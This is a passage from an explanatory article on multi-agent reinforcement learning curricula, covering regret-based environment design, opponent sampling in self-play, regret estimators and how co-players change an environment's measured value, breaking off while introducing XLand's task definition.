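# How co-players change the measured value of training environments in multi-agent curricula

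## Multi-agent curricula and the scores that steer them

A multi-agent curriculum automatically chooses, during training, which environments a learning agent plays next and which other agents it meets there. Most curricula score each environment and return more often to those with high scores. When other agents share an environment, its score depends on which agents they are.

Whether a laser tag map is worth training on depends on the opponent. A grid map full of winding hallways is hard against an opponent that hides around a corner and waits, because the learner has to search the hallways and can walk into a shot at any bend. The same map is fairly easy against an opponent that attacks head-on, because the opponent comes to the learner and the walls give cover. Without the walls, the head-on attacker becomes the more dangerous opponent. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023)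 uses similar examples, as illustrations rather than findings, to argue that a curriculum should choose maps and opponents together.

Work on joint curricula still builds on two older lines of research, one on choosing environments for an agent that trains alone and the other on choosing opponents in a given environment. The basic methods of both predate 2025.

### Terms from reinforcement learning and game theory

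In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. The agent that a curriculum trains is the *student*, and any other agent in the environment is a *co-player*. A co-player is an *opponent* if its interests conflict with the student's and a *partner* if the two share a reward.

A *policy* is an agent's rule for acting. It takes what the agent observes and gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. For example, "turn left at every junction" is a policy for a maze. The *return* is the total reward that an agent collects in an episode, which is one play from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so an agent that reaches the exit sooner gets a higher return.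 With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for reaching the exit adds about 0.35 to the return at step 10 and about 0.12 at step 20.

A *best response* is the policy that earns the highest return against a given co-player in a given environment. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when both play each move with probability one third.

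In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess. In a *common-reward game*, every agent receives the same reward, as when two cooks share a kitchen and both score a point for each soup they serve. Many games mix the two. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the example of football, where teammates share a reward and the two teams play a zero-sum game against each other. The best policy for an agent alone in a maze depends only on the maze, but Samvelyan points out that in games like these an agent's optimal policy depends on the policies of all the other agents.

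### Choosing environments for one student

A developer who wants an agent to handle mazes in general usually writes a simulator and leaves some settings open, such as the positions of the walls, the start and the goal, because this is easier than drawing each maze by hand. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls these open settings *free parameters*. It defines *unsupervised environment design* (UED) as the problem of choosing their values automatically so that the resulting environments suit the student agent's current ability. A complete set of values, written $\theta$, specifies one environment, which many papers call a level.

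UED methods share a loop in which a *teacher* proposes an environment and the student plays it. The method then uses the record of that play to compute an *environment score*, which is meant to estimate how much the student would learn from more practice there. The score determines whether the environment stays in a store and how often the student replays it. As the student improves, the scores change and the teacher proposes other environments. The teacher may be a neural network with its own training or just a random generator whose output is filtered.

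Domain randomisation is the crudest version. It draws every free parameter uniformly at random, regardless of the student, which amounts to giving all environments the same score. The technique comes from robotics. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The hope was that, with enough variety, the real world would look to the network like one more variation. On real images, the detector located objects to within 1.5 cm. The method suits mazes less well because randomly placed blocks seldom form walls.

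At the opposite extreme, a teacher can look for the environment in which the student's return is lowest. Dennis and colleagues showed that such a teacher walls off the goal, so the student gets the lowest possible return and learns nothing.

To fix this, they scored environments by *regret*, the best achievable return in an environment minus the student's return there. If the best policy for a maze earns 0.9 and the student averages 0.3, the regret is 0.6. If the goal is unreachable, every policy earns zero, so the regret is zero. Regret is also zero in a maze that the student already solves as fast as possible. High scores therefore go only to mazes that some policy can solve but the student cannot yet.

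The training aim that goes with this score is *minimax regret*: find the policy whose largest regret, over all possible environments, is as small as it can be. With $V^{\theta}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$, the aim is

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\pi^*} V^{\theta}(\pi^*) - V^{\theta}(\pi)\Big].$$

A simple example with two mazes, one impossible and one solvable for a return of 1, shows why the subtraction matters. A student that solves the solvable maze and a student that stands still both have a worst-case return of 0, because of the impossible maze. But the first student has a worst-case regret of 0, and the second has a worst-case regret of 1. More generally, Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the rewards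 for success are clearly higher than the rewards for failure. Such a policy doesn't always exist. For example, two environments may look identical to the student but require opposite first moves that it cannot take back.

Nobody knows the best policy for every maze, so a method needs a substitute. The same paper's algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second learner for this. The teacher builds a maze object by object. The student (the "protagonist") and the second learner (the "antagonist") then each play the maze several times, separately, and the score is the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return. Training pushes the teacher and the antagonist to raise this difference and the student to lower it. Because faster solutions earn more, the difference tends to be largest on the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the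 student does not, so the mazes gradually get harder. Dennis and colleagues proved that the student ends up with a minimax-regret policy if the learners reach a Nash equilibrium in which the teacher and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible to the student, but they acknowledged that multi-agent learning may never converge to such an equilibrium.

Their tests used hand-designed mazes that no agent had seen in training. PAIRED's students solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Students trained by the return-minimising teacher solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained with domain randomisation solved neither. These figures are rough because they come from ten trials for each of five training runs, but the gap between 40% and 0% is hard to explain by chance.

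Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates environments at random and chooses which ones to repeat. In *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), a weighted coin flip before each episode decides between a new environment and a replay of an old one. After the episode, the method scores the environment by the average size of the student's errors in predicting its own return. The score is meant to be high for environments at the edge of the student's ability, where the student sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so its predictions are often wrong. In environments that are far too hard, the student fails steadily and soon learns to predict its return well.

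The chance of replaying a stored environment mixes a share based on scores, $P_S$, with a share based on staleness, $P_C$:

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C.$$

For $P_S$, the method ranks the environments by score and, in the simplest setting, weights each by one over its rank. Three stored environments A, B and C, in order of score, get shares of about 55%, 27% and 18%. For $P_C$, the method counts the episodes since the student last played each one. Counts of 10, 50 and 40 give shares of 10%, 50% and 40%. With $\rho = 0.1$, the mixture is roughly 50%, 30% and 20%. The staleness term is there because the student has changed since it last played each environment, so the stored score describes an earlier version of it. In a single-agent maze, the student is the only thing that changes between plays.

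PLR improved performance on unseen environments in 10 of the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark of procedurally generated video games. But its score was not regret, and it had no guarantee like PAIRED's. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) scored environments by estimated regret and trained the student only on replays. The student still plays newly generated environments, but only so that the method can score them. With these changes, the method guarantees that the student follows a minimax-regret policy at a Nash equilibrium. In maze and car-racing experiments, the student also did better on unfamiliar courses than one trained with ordinary PLR, while training on less data.

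The same paper reported a flaw in PAIRED. When generating racing tracks, its teacher often produced simple ones that happened to favour the antagonist. The antagonist never shares a track with the student, so it is not a co-player, but the score still came to reflect the antagonist as much as the track.

Later methods keep most of this approach. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) added a step that makes small edits to high-regret environments, so that complex environments develop from simple ones. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, state the aim in the same min-max form and call exact regret intractable for many complex tasks. They note that replay methods have generally beaten trained generators, though in their own experiments random generation broke down as environments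 grew larger. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still samples stored environments using PLR's mixture of score and staleness.

### Choosing co-players

In competitive games, the curriculum has traditionally come from the opponents. The simplest method is *self-play*, in which the student plays against copies of itself. The opponent gets stronger as the student does, so nobody has to measure difficulty. DeepMind (2019) traces the combination of learning systems and self-play back to TD-Gammon, a 1992 backgammon program by IBM researchers. Self-play later produced superhuman programs for chess and Go.

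The best-known weakness of self-play is that it can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a student of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Training against a copy of itself, it learns to play paper. The copy then plays paper too, so the student learns to play scissors, and then rock again. Each new policy beats the last one, but the student is no better than when it started. Real games are more complicated, but Samvelyan describes the same problem there, with agents forgetting how to play against earlier versions of themselves.

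Fictitious self-play addresses this by training the student against past strategies. It is based on fictitious play, a 1951 model in which each player responds to the average of the others' past strategies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) notes that these averages converge to Nash equilibria in certain classes of games. It describes a version for learning agents that uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response and replaces the averaging with supervised learning on recorded play. Later work often uses the name for a simpler method, in which the trainer saves frozen copies of the student during training and draws each opponent uniformly from all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, a student that faces all three moves equally often gains nothing by switching between them.

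Uniform sampling is wasteful, though. After long training most of the saved copies are weak, and the student learns little from beating them yet again. The developers of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, met this problem with *prioritised fictitious self-play*. As *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* sets out, the scheme keeps an estimate of the student's win rate against every saved opponent. Write $x_B$ for the win rate against opponent $B$. The chance that $B$ comes up next is

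$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}.$$

The sum runs over all saved opponents, and $f$ turns a win rate into a weight. The default is the "hard" weighting, $f(x) = (1-x)^p$ with $p > 0$. An opponent that the student always beats gets a weight of zero, and a larger $p$ concentrates play on the opponents that beat the student most often. The table applies this weighting to three past opponents and compares it with uniform sampling and with $x(1-x)$, an alternative weighting that AlphaStar also used.

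| Past opponent | Student's win rate $x$ | Uniform | $(1-x)$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| B | 0.5 | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| C | 0.2 | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The hard weighting is meant to make the student harder to exploit. A student that maximises its average win rate can ignore a rare strategy that beats it every time, because one bad match-up hardly moves the average. The hard weighting prevents this by making the student play its worst match-ups most often. But because the weighting is based on losses rather than regret, it also favours opponents that are far too strong for the student, just as a return-minimising teacher favours a maze with no way to the goal. AlphaStar's developers recognised that games against much stronger opponents can be wasted too, and for struggling agents they switched to $x(1-x)$, which peaks where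 the student wins half its games. Mead and colleagues describe a method that ranks environments by the same expression, under the name *learnability*, with the rate of solving the environment in place of the win rate.

AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games in self-play, 50% against past players under the prioritised scheme, and 15% against either past versions of the main agents that they could no longer beat or opponents trained specifically to find their weaknesses. The finished program ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's online ladder, so the approach works at scale.

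### One game with both left open

PLR keeps one score per environment regardless of the opponent, and prioritised fictitious self-play keeps one win rate per opponent regardless of the map. Neither method can record that the hallway map is hard against one opponent and easy against another.

Samvelyan and colleagues introduced a formal model called the *underspecified partially observable stochastic game*. In a stochastic game, several agents act in a shared world, their joint actions determine what happens next, and each agent collects its own rewards. "Partially observable" means that an agent may see only part of the world, as in a maze with walls. "Underspecified" means, as in UED, that the designer has left some parameters open.

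Only a few parts matter for a curriculum. There are the free parameters $\theta$, which fix the environment once they have values. There is the student's policy $\pi_i$, and there are the policies of all the co-players, written $\pi_{-i}$ ("everyone except $i$"). And there is a value that depends on all of these:

$$V^{\theta}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r^i_t\Big],$$

the expected discounted return of the student when it plays $\pi_i$ in environment $\theta$ alongside co-players that play $\pi_{-i}$. Here $r^i_t$ is the student's own reward at step $t$.

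With a single agent, $\pi_{-i}$ drops out and the definition reduces to the one Dennis and colleagues used for mazes. With several agents, it covers opponents, partners and mixtures of the two, although the method Samvelyan and colleagues built on it handles only competitive two-player games. In the laser-tag example, $\theta$ is the hallway map and $\pi_i$ is the current student. Replacing the hiding opponent with the head-on attacker raises $V^{\theta}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$, even though the map and the student stay the same. The best response also changes, and regret is the best response's return minus the student's.

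## How the co-player enters an environment's score

Let $c$ be the co-player's policy. The student's regret in environment $\theta$ is then

$$R(\theta, c) = V(\text{best response};\ \theta, c) - V(\text{student};\ \theta, c).$$

Regret is the difference between what the best possible player would have earned in the student's place and what the student earns. A new co-player changes both amounts, so regret can rise or fall as the co-player gets stronger. The invented returns below illustrate this for the hallway map, where tagging the opponent earns 1, getting tagged earns −1 and a draw earns 0.

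| Opponent on the hallway map | Best response's return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in a far corner | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Attacks head-on | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Hides around a corner and waits | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Plays almost perfectly | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Regret is high against the weakest opponent, which stands still, because this student often fails to find it. The student loses nearly every game against the near-perfect opponent, but so would any other player, so regret is close to zero, as it is in a maze with an unreachable goal. Samvelyan and colleagues extend minimax regret to this setting by seeking a policy whose largest regret, over all combinations of environment and co-player, is as small as possible.

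### Best response, equilibrium value or second agent

The best response is a hard standard to meet because it is tailored to one co-player, and the student may not know which co-player it is facing. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the best response to any fixed move earns 1. A student's expected returns against always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors add up to zero whatever it plays, so at least one of them is zero or less, and the student's regret against that co-player is at least 1. Even the equilibrium player, who plays each move a third of the time, has a regret of 1 against always-rock.

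Another option is to compare the student with the game's equilibrium value, $v(\theta)$, which is what the student would earn if both sides played a Nash equilibrium. A third is to compare it with a second trained agent, as PAIRED does for single agents. The table applies all three options to a student that always plays rock, with a second agent that always plays paper.

| Co-player | Student's return | Regret (best response) | Gap to equilibrium value | Gap to second agent |
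|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium value of rock-paper-scissors is 0 whoever the co-player is, so only the student's return moves the fourth column. In two-player zero-sum games, regret splits neatly into two parts:

$$R(\theta, c) = \big[V(\text{best response};\ \theta, c) - v(\theta)\big] + \big[v(\theta) - V(\text{student};\ \theta, c)\big].$$

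The first bracket is the co-player's *exploitability* in that environment, meaning how much more than $v(\theta)$ an opponent built to beat it can score. It is never negative, because an equilibrium policy guarantees $v(\theta)$. The second bracket is the student's shortfall from equilibrium play. Against always-rock, the whole regret of 1 comes from the first bracket, because the student does no worse than an equilibrium player would but fails to exploit the co-player's flaw.

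The bottom row shows that a strong co-player can fail to expose a student's weakness. Any policy earns 0 against the equilibrium player, so a student who always plays rock has zero regret there, even though anyone who noticed the habit could beat the student every time. To expose that weakness, the curriculum has to include a co-player that plays paper.

I don't expect the equilibrium value to replace the best response in general. Computing it requires solving the game, and outside two-player zero-sum games there may be more than one. Two cooks who have to pass each other in a narrow kitchen can settle on passing on either side, and if one side leaves them further from the stove, the two equilibria have different values.

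The choice of comparator also doesn't determine what policy the student ends up with. Samvelyan and colleagues measure regret against the best response, but they proved that in fully observable two-player zero-sum games, if training itself reaches equilibrium, their student plays a Nash equilibrium in every environment the curriculum still uses.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used best responses to measure a whole set of policies at once. Their measure, NashConv, adds up how much each player would gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are. Each gain is a regret of the kind defined above. They computed NashConv for Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. But in a game like laser tag, finding even an approximate best response means training a new agent for each pair of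 map and opponent, and a curriculum may generate thousands of maps.

A second trained agent takes much less compute, since the same agent can be used on every map. But it is usually not a best response, so the gap can understate regret or even turn negative, as it does against always-scissors. The score also depends on the second agent's training history. Hallway maps with hiders will look valuable if it has practised against hiders and worthless if it hasn't. Both agents also have to face the same co-player, or the gap will reflect the difference between co-players as well as the difference in skill.

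### Estimates from the student's own games

Replay methods such as PLR usually do without a second agent and estimate regret from the student's own games. For this they use the student's value function $\hat V(o_t)$, a learned prediction of the return still to come, given what the student observes at step $t$. The prediction error at each step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(o_{t+1}) - \hat V(o_t),$$

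which is positive if the step went better than the student predicted and negative if it went worse. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, name two estimators as the most common. *Positive Value Loss* (PVL) averages the good surprises over an episode of length $T$ and counts the bad ones as zero:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\ 0\Big).$$

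Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) uses the highest return the student has ever achieved in the environment, $R_{\max}$, as a stand-in for the best response:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - \hat V(o_t)\big).$$

Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and is not meant to estimate regret. Rutherford and colleagues justify it as the product of $p$, the chance of getting a success to learn from, and $1-p$, the room for improvement.

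None of these formulas contains $c$, so the co-player affects them only through the rewards, the success rate and the predictions. The predictions are a weak point because a student often can't tell at the start of a game which opponent it is facing, so it makes one prediction for all of them.

Suppose a student meets three opponents equally often on the same map. It wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against them, and a best response would win every game. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The student can't tell the opponents apart, so it always predicts 0.5. If each game is a single step, a win exceeds the prediction by 0.5 and a loss adds nothing, so the average PVL against an opponent is $0.5p$, where $p$ is the student's win rate against that opponent.

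| Opponent | Win rate $p$ | Regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

PVL ranks the opponents in exactly the wrong order, because the weaker the co-player, the more the student's wins exceed its predictions. MaxMC can't distinguish the opponents. Both scores would improve if the student could recognise each opponent and correctly predict its own win rate against each one. PVL would then equal $p(1-p)$, and MaxMC would equal $1-p$, which here is the true regret. A stronger co-player would therefore raise MaxMC, but only after the student's first win. Before that, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and the score is 0 or slightly negative. An old win against a much weaker co-player also still counts towards $R_{\max}$.

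Learnability avoids this problem because it doesn't use predictions. But as the co-player gets stronger, learnability rises until the student wins half its games and then falls, so it gives the weak and the strong opponent the same score, although the student has nine times as much regret against the strong one. Learnability can also be high when luck decides the outcome and there is nothing to learn. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors at random, every student wins a third of its rounds. However long the student trains, its regret is zero and learnability stays at 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

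### How well the estimates do in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested the estimators in JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots drive to a goal using distance sensors. They took an agent that PLR had trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They reran the agent on these maps and compared the scores with its success rate. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that maps the agent had already mastered got scores as high as maps it could still learn from.

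The same problem appeared in the maps the curricula had stored. With either estimator, PLR's stored maps had an average success rate of about 85%, and the student almost always solved the median map. The average learnability of these maps was 0.01 to 0.02. For ACCEL, the method that edits high-regret environments, average success rates were higher, at 94% to 97%. A student trained with these curricula spends most of its training on maps it can already solve.

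Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor predictions are the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't judge its prospects well. Their evidence doesn't count against regret itself. In the single-robot version, they approximated true regret by keeping only solvable maps and scoring each by $1-p$. Robots trained with this score were about as robust as those trained on learnability, and both did better than robots trained with the standard methods on the maps where each performed worst.

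They could not run this comparison with several robots, because regret is hard to measure when the other robots are part of each robot's environment. They trained four robots together and scored each map by the sum of the individual learnabilities, $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. PVL and MaxMC were averaged over the robots. Training on learnability again beat the standard methods, which did no better than training on random maps. But a map's score depends on which robots are driving on it. If one robot learns to block a corridor, another robot's $p_i$ falls and the score changes, even though the walls are the same. The study also considered only deterministic environments that end in success or failure. For other settings it suggests using the variance of the rewards, which a randomly acting co-player would also inflate.

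Two later estimators try to repair the regret estimate itself. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, split regret into an error in predicting values, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value. They argue that PVL covers only the first of these. The gap in future value also depends on how well the agent understands what its actions lead to, so they train a model to predict the next state and add its average error to the score:

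$$\widehat{R} = \text{PVL} + \alpha \cdot (\text{average error in predicting the next state}).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is positive. TRACED also prioritizes environments whose replay tends to be followed by lower scores on other environments. Cho and colleagues call this drop *Co-Learnability*. On unfamiliar mazes, students trained with TRACED for 10,000 updates did at least as well as students trained with the older methods for 20,000.

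I'd be wary of the added term when a co-player is present. The model predicts the next state from only the current state and the student's action, so anything unpredictable about the co-player raises the error. An opponent that moves at random would keep the score high even if the student already played perfectly against it.

Mead and colleagues start from the observation that PVL rewards pleasant surprises, while hard environments mostly bring disappointments. Their estimator, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks at the best position the student reached in an episode. For an episode of length $T$ that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, they use the bound

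$$\text{regret} \ \ge\ \max_{0 \le n \le T}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n V(s_n)\Big] - V(s_0),$$

where $V$ is the true expected return of the student's policy. Suppose the student expects 0.3 at the start and later reaches a position from which it expects 0.8. Ignoring discounting, some policy can earn at least 0.8, namely the one that repeats the same moves to that position and carries on from there. Regret is then at least 0.5. The full estimator uses learned predictions, averages over the steps of the episode and sets the score to zero if the student has never solved the environment.

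In the example with three opponents, this estimator gives 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, up to a constant factor, which is the right order. But the bound assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same moves always lead to the same position. If the student got into a good position because an opponent happened to walk into its line of fire, repeating the moves may not work, and the regret estimate is too high.

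Mead and colleagues tested their estimator in single-agent mazes, where it improved both PLR and ACCEL. The improvement was clearest in mazes where the student may have to fetch a key to open a door. PLR with PVL or MaxMC did very badly in those mazes, and training on learnability also did poorly, so learnability's success in JaxNav does not carry over to every task. Cho and colleagues built TRACED for single agents too, in mazes and on terrain for a two-legged walker, but they also compared it with learnability in the multi-robot version of JaxNav. All of these estimators were designed mainly to rank environments for one student, and none of them scores the co-player.

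### When value lies in the pair

A curriculum that scores environments and co-players separately can go wrong even with perfect regret estimates. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up game with four environments and three co-players, in which a table gives the student's regret for each pairing.

| | $\pi_A$ | $\pi_B$ | $\pi_C$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
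| $\theta_2$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| $\theta_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| $\theta_4$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The ranking of environments by value is different for each co-player. Against $\pi_A$, $\theta_1$ is the most valuable environment and $\theta_2$ the least. Against $\pi_B$, these two swap places. Against $\pi_C$, three environments tie and $\theta_1$ comes last.

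A teacher that considers only environments picks $\theta_3$, which has the highest row average, and one that considers only co-players picks $\pi_C$, which has the highest column average. Together, these choices give a regret of 0.4, while the best pair, $(\theta_1, \pi_A)$, gives 0.6. Choosing one after the other by the same averages doesn't help, because every co-player gives 0.4 with $\theta_3$ and no environment gives more than 0.4 with $\pi_C$.

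The remaining calculations with this table are not in the paper. The best pair combines a row and a column that are both below average. If co-players and environments contributed to regret independently, one could predict each entry by adding its row average to its column average and subtracting the overall average. For the best pair this gives

$$0.325 + 0.300 - 0.333 \approx 0.29,$$

less than half of the actual 0.6. The other 0.31 comes from the interaction, that is, from this particular co-player in this particular environment. The same comparison for the whole table attributes about 92% of the variance to interactions, 7.5% to environments and less than 1% to co-players.

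Those percentages come from a table made up to illustrate the problem, so they don't measure how large the interaction is in real games. Samvelyan and colleagues also found the interaction in their measured regret estimates for laser tag and car racing, where the best pair of environment and co-player again differed from the pair formed by choosing each separately.

### Maps differ in how much the co-player matters

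Earlier evidence that co-player dependence varies between maps comes from Lanctot and colleagues. They trained pairs of agents in several two-player games, repeating each experiment with different random seeds. Afterwards they let agents from different runs play each other. An agent that has learned to play the game in general should do about as well with a stranger as with its training companion, because both went through the same kind of training. The measure, *joint policy correlation*, compares the average total return of agents that trained together, $\bar D$, with that of agents that did not, $\bar O$:

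$$\text{loss} = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In one version of laser tag, a player scores a point for tagging the other twice, and the tagged player reappears elsewhere without losing any points. In gathering, the players collect apples and can't tag each other. In pathfind, each player gets a point once both have reached their destinations.

| Game and map | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss with mixed co-players |
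|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | below 0 |

Under the same laser tag rules, changing the co-player reduced the return by a third on the smallest of three maps, where the agents can see almost everything, and by more than two thirds on the largest. In gathering and pathfind, changing the co-player made little difference, presumably because, as Lanctot and colleagues suggest, those games need no coordination. These losses are as the paper reports them, although its averages for small3 give a loss of about 61% rather than 62.5%.

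The evidence comes from only three laser tag maps, and agents also saw a smaller share of the larger ones, so the effects of size and visibility can't be separated. The measured loss isn't regret, because nobody computed best responses. Still, the results show that $V(\text{student};\ \theta, c)$ can depend strongly on the co-player $c$ on one map and much less on another. A score measured against a single co-player is therefore more trustworthy on some maps than on others, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

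How much a map's value depends on the co-player varies with both the map and the way the student was trained. For the runs in the last column, Lanctot and colleagues trained agents as approximate best responses to mixtures of other policies, instead of against a single companion. The loss on small4 fell from 71.7% to 15.0%, while agents that had trained together scored only slightly less than before.

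### Duplicate co-players

If one co-player is not enough, the obvious remedy is to average over a population:

$$S(\theta) = \sum_c w_c\, R(\theta, c).$$

The weights $w_c$ add up to 1. Equal weights look neutral, but they depend on how many times each behaviour happens to appear in the population. Suppose two more copies of $\pi_A$ join the three co-players in the table above. The environments' new averages are:

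| Population | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\theta_3$ | $\theta_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_A, \pi_B, \pi_C$ | 0.30 | 0.33 | **0.40** | 0.30 |
| $\pi_A, \pi_A, \pi_A, \pi_B, \pi_C$ | **0.42** | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The top environment changes from $\theta_3$ to $\theta_1$, and $\theta_2$ drops from second place to last. The student has not changed, and the population contains no new behaviour. One extra copy of $\pi_A$ would not have been enough, because $\theta_1$ takes the lead only when $\pi_A$ has more than five ninths of the total weight, with the rest split equally between $\pi_B$ and $\pi_C$.

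Near-identical opponents arise easily in fictitious self-play. If the student hardly changes for a while, its saved copies fill the population, and the environments that are valuable against them rise in the ranking.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way of averaging that copies do not distort. The method is for evaluating agents rather than training them, but it addresses the same problem, since a benchmark with many similar tasks favours the agents that are good at those tasks. The method, *Nash averaging*, sets up a game in which two imaginary players each choose a weighted team of agents and try to beat the other's team. The weights at a Nash equilibrium of this game replace the equal weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

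Their example has three agents in a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. On a scale where 0 means evenly matched, all three average 0, as they should. Adding a second copy of C changes the plain averages to −1.15 for A and +1.15 for B, because A now loses to two opponents and B beats two. The Nash weights are one third each for A and B, and the two copies of C split C's original third equally, so all four agents stay at 0.

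When agents are scored on tasks, one imaginary player weights the agents to raise the overall score and the other weights the tasks to lower it. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method to published results for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place. The researchers concluded that the best programs of the time had appeared superhuman on average because the benchmark contained too many games that suited programs.

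Nash averaging has several limits, some of which matter more for curricula than for benchmarks:

- The weights can jump. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, an agent that carries half the weight drops to zero after an arbitrarily small change in the results. Saved copies of a student are near-duplicates with noisy results, so a curriculum could swing between co-players for no good reason.
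- It may ignore most of the data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the equilibrium can put all its weight on a few tasks, and that invariance to copies leaves no way to mark some tasks as more important than others. A designer may want a common type of opponent to count for more.
- It depends on who is in the pool. If no agent in the pool hides, the method can't tell that two maps differ in how well they suit hiding.
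- The guarantee is for two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that extensions to more players and other kinds of games do not always keep the invariance to copies.

Balduzzi and colleagues themselves doubted that such an adversarial method was the best way to build automated curricula.

It also can't recover the best pair in the regret table. One way to apply the idea to the table is to let one player choose environments to raise the student's regret and the other choose weights on the co-players to lower it. The environment $\theta_3$ gives 0.4 whatever the weights are, and equal weights on the three distinct behaviours keep every other environment below that. Adding copies of $\pi_A$ doesn't rule out those weights, so no environment overtakes $\theta_3$. However, averaging over co-players still hides the regret of 0.6 at $(\theta_1, \pi_A)$.

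## Selecting environments and opponents together

A curriculum can find a pair like $(\theta_1, \pi_A)$ only if it scores each environment together with the co-player in it. DeepMind's XLand project did a version of this in 2021 by filtering whole combinations of map, game and co-players. In 2023, MAESTRO ranked pairs of map and opponent by estimated regret.

### XLand's filter

XLand is a simulated 3D world with ramps, raised floors and objects that players can carry. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define a task there so that it includes the co-players:

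$$x = \big(w,\ (g_1, \ldots, g_n),\ (\pi_2, \ldots, \pi_n)\big).$$

The world $w$ fixes the layout, the objects and the starting positions. Each player $i$ has a goal $g_i$, such as "hold the yellow sphere" or "see the opponent", and doesn't know the other players' goals. One agent is in training, and the other players follow the policies $\pi_2, \ldots, \pi_n$. The agent in training earns 1 for every time step in which its goal holds. An episode lasts 900 steps, so returns run from 0 to 900.

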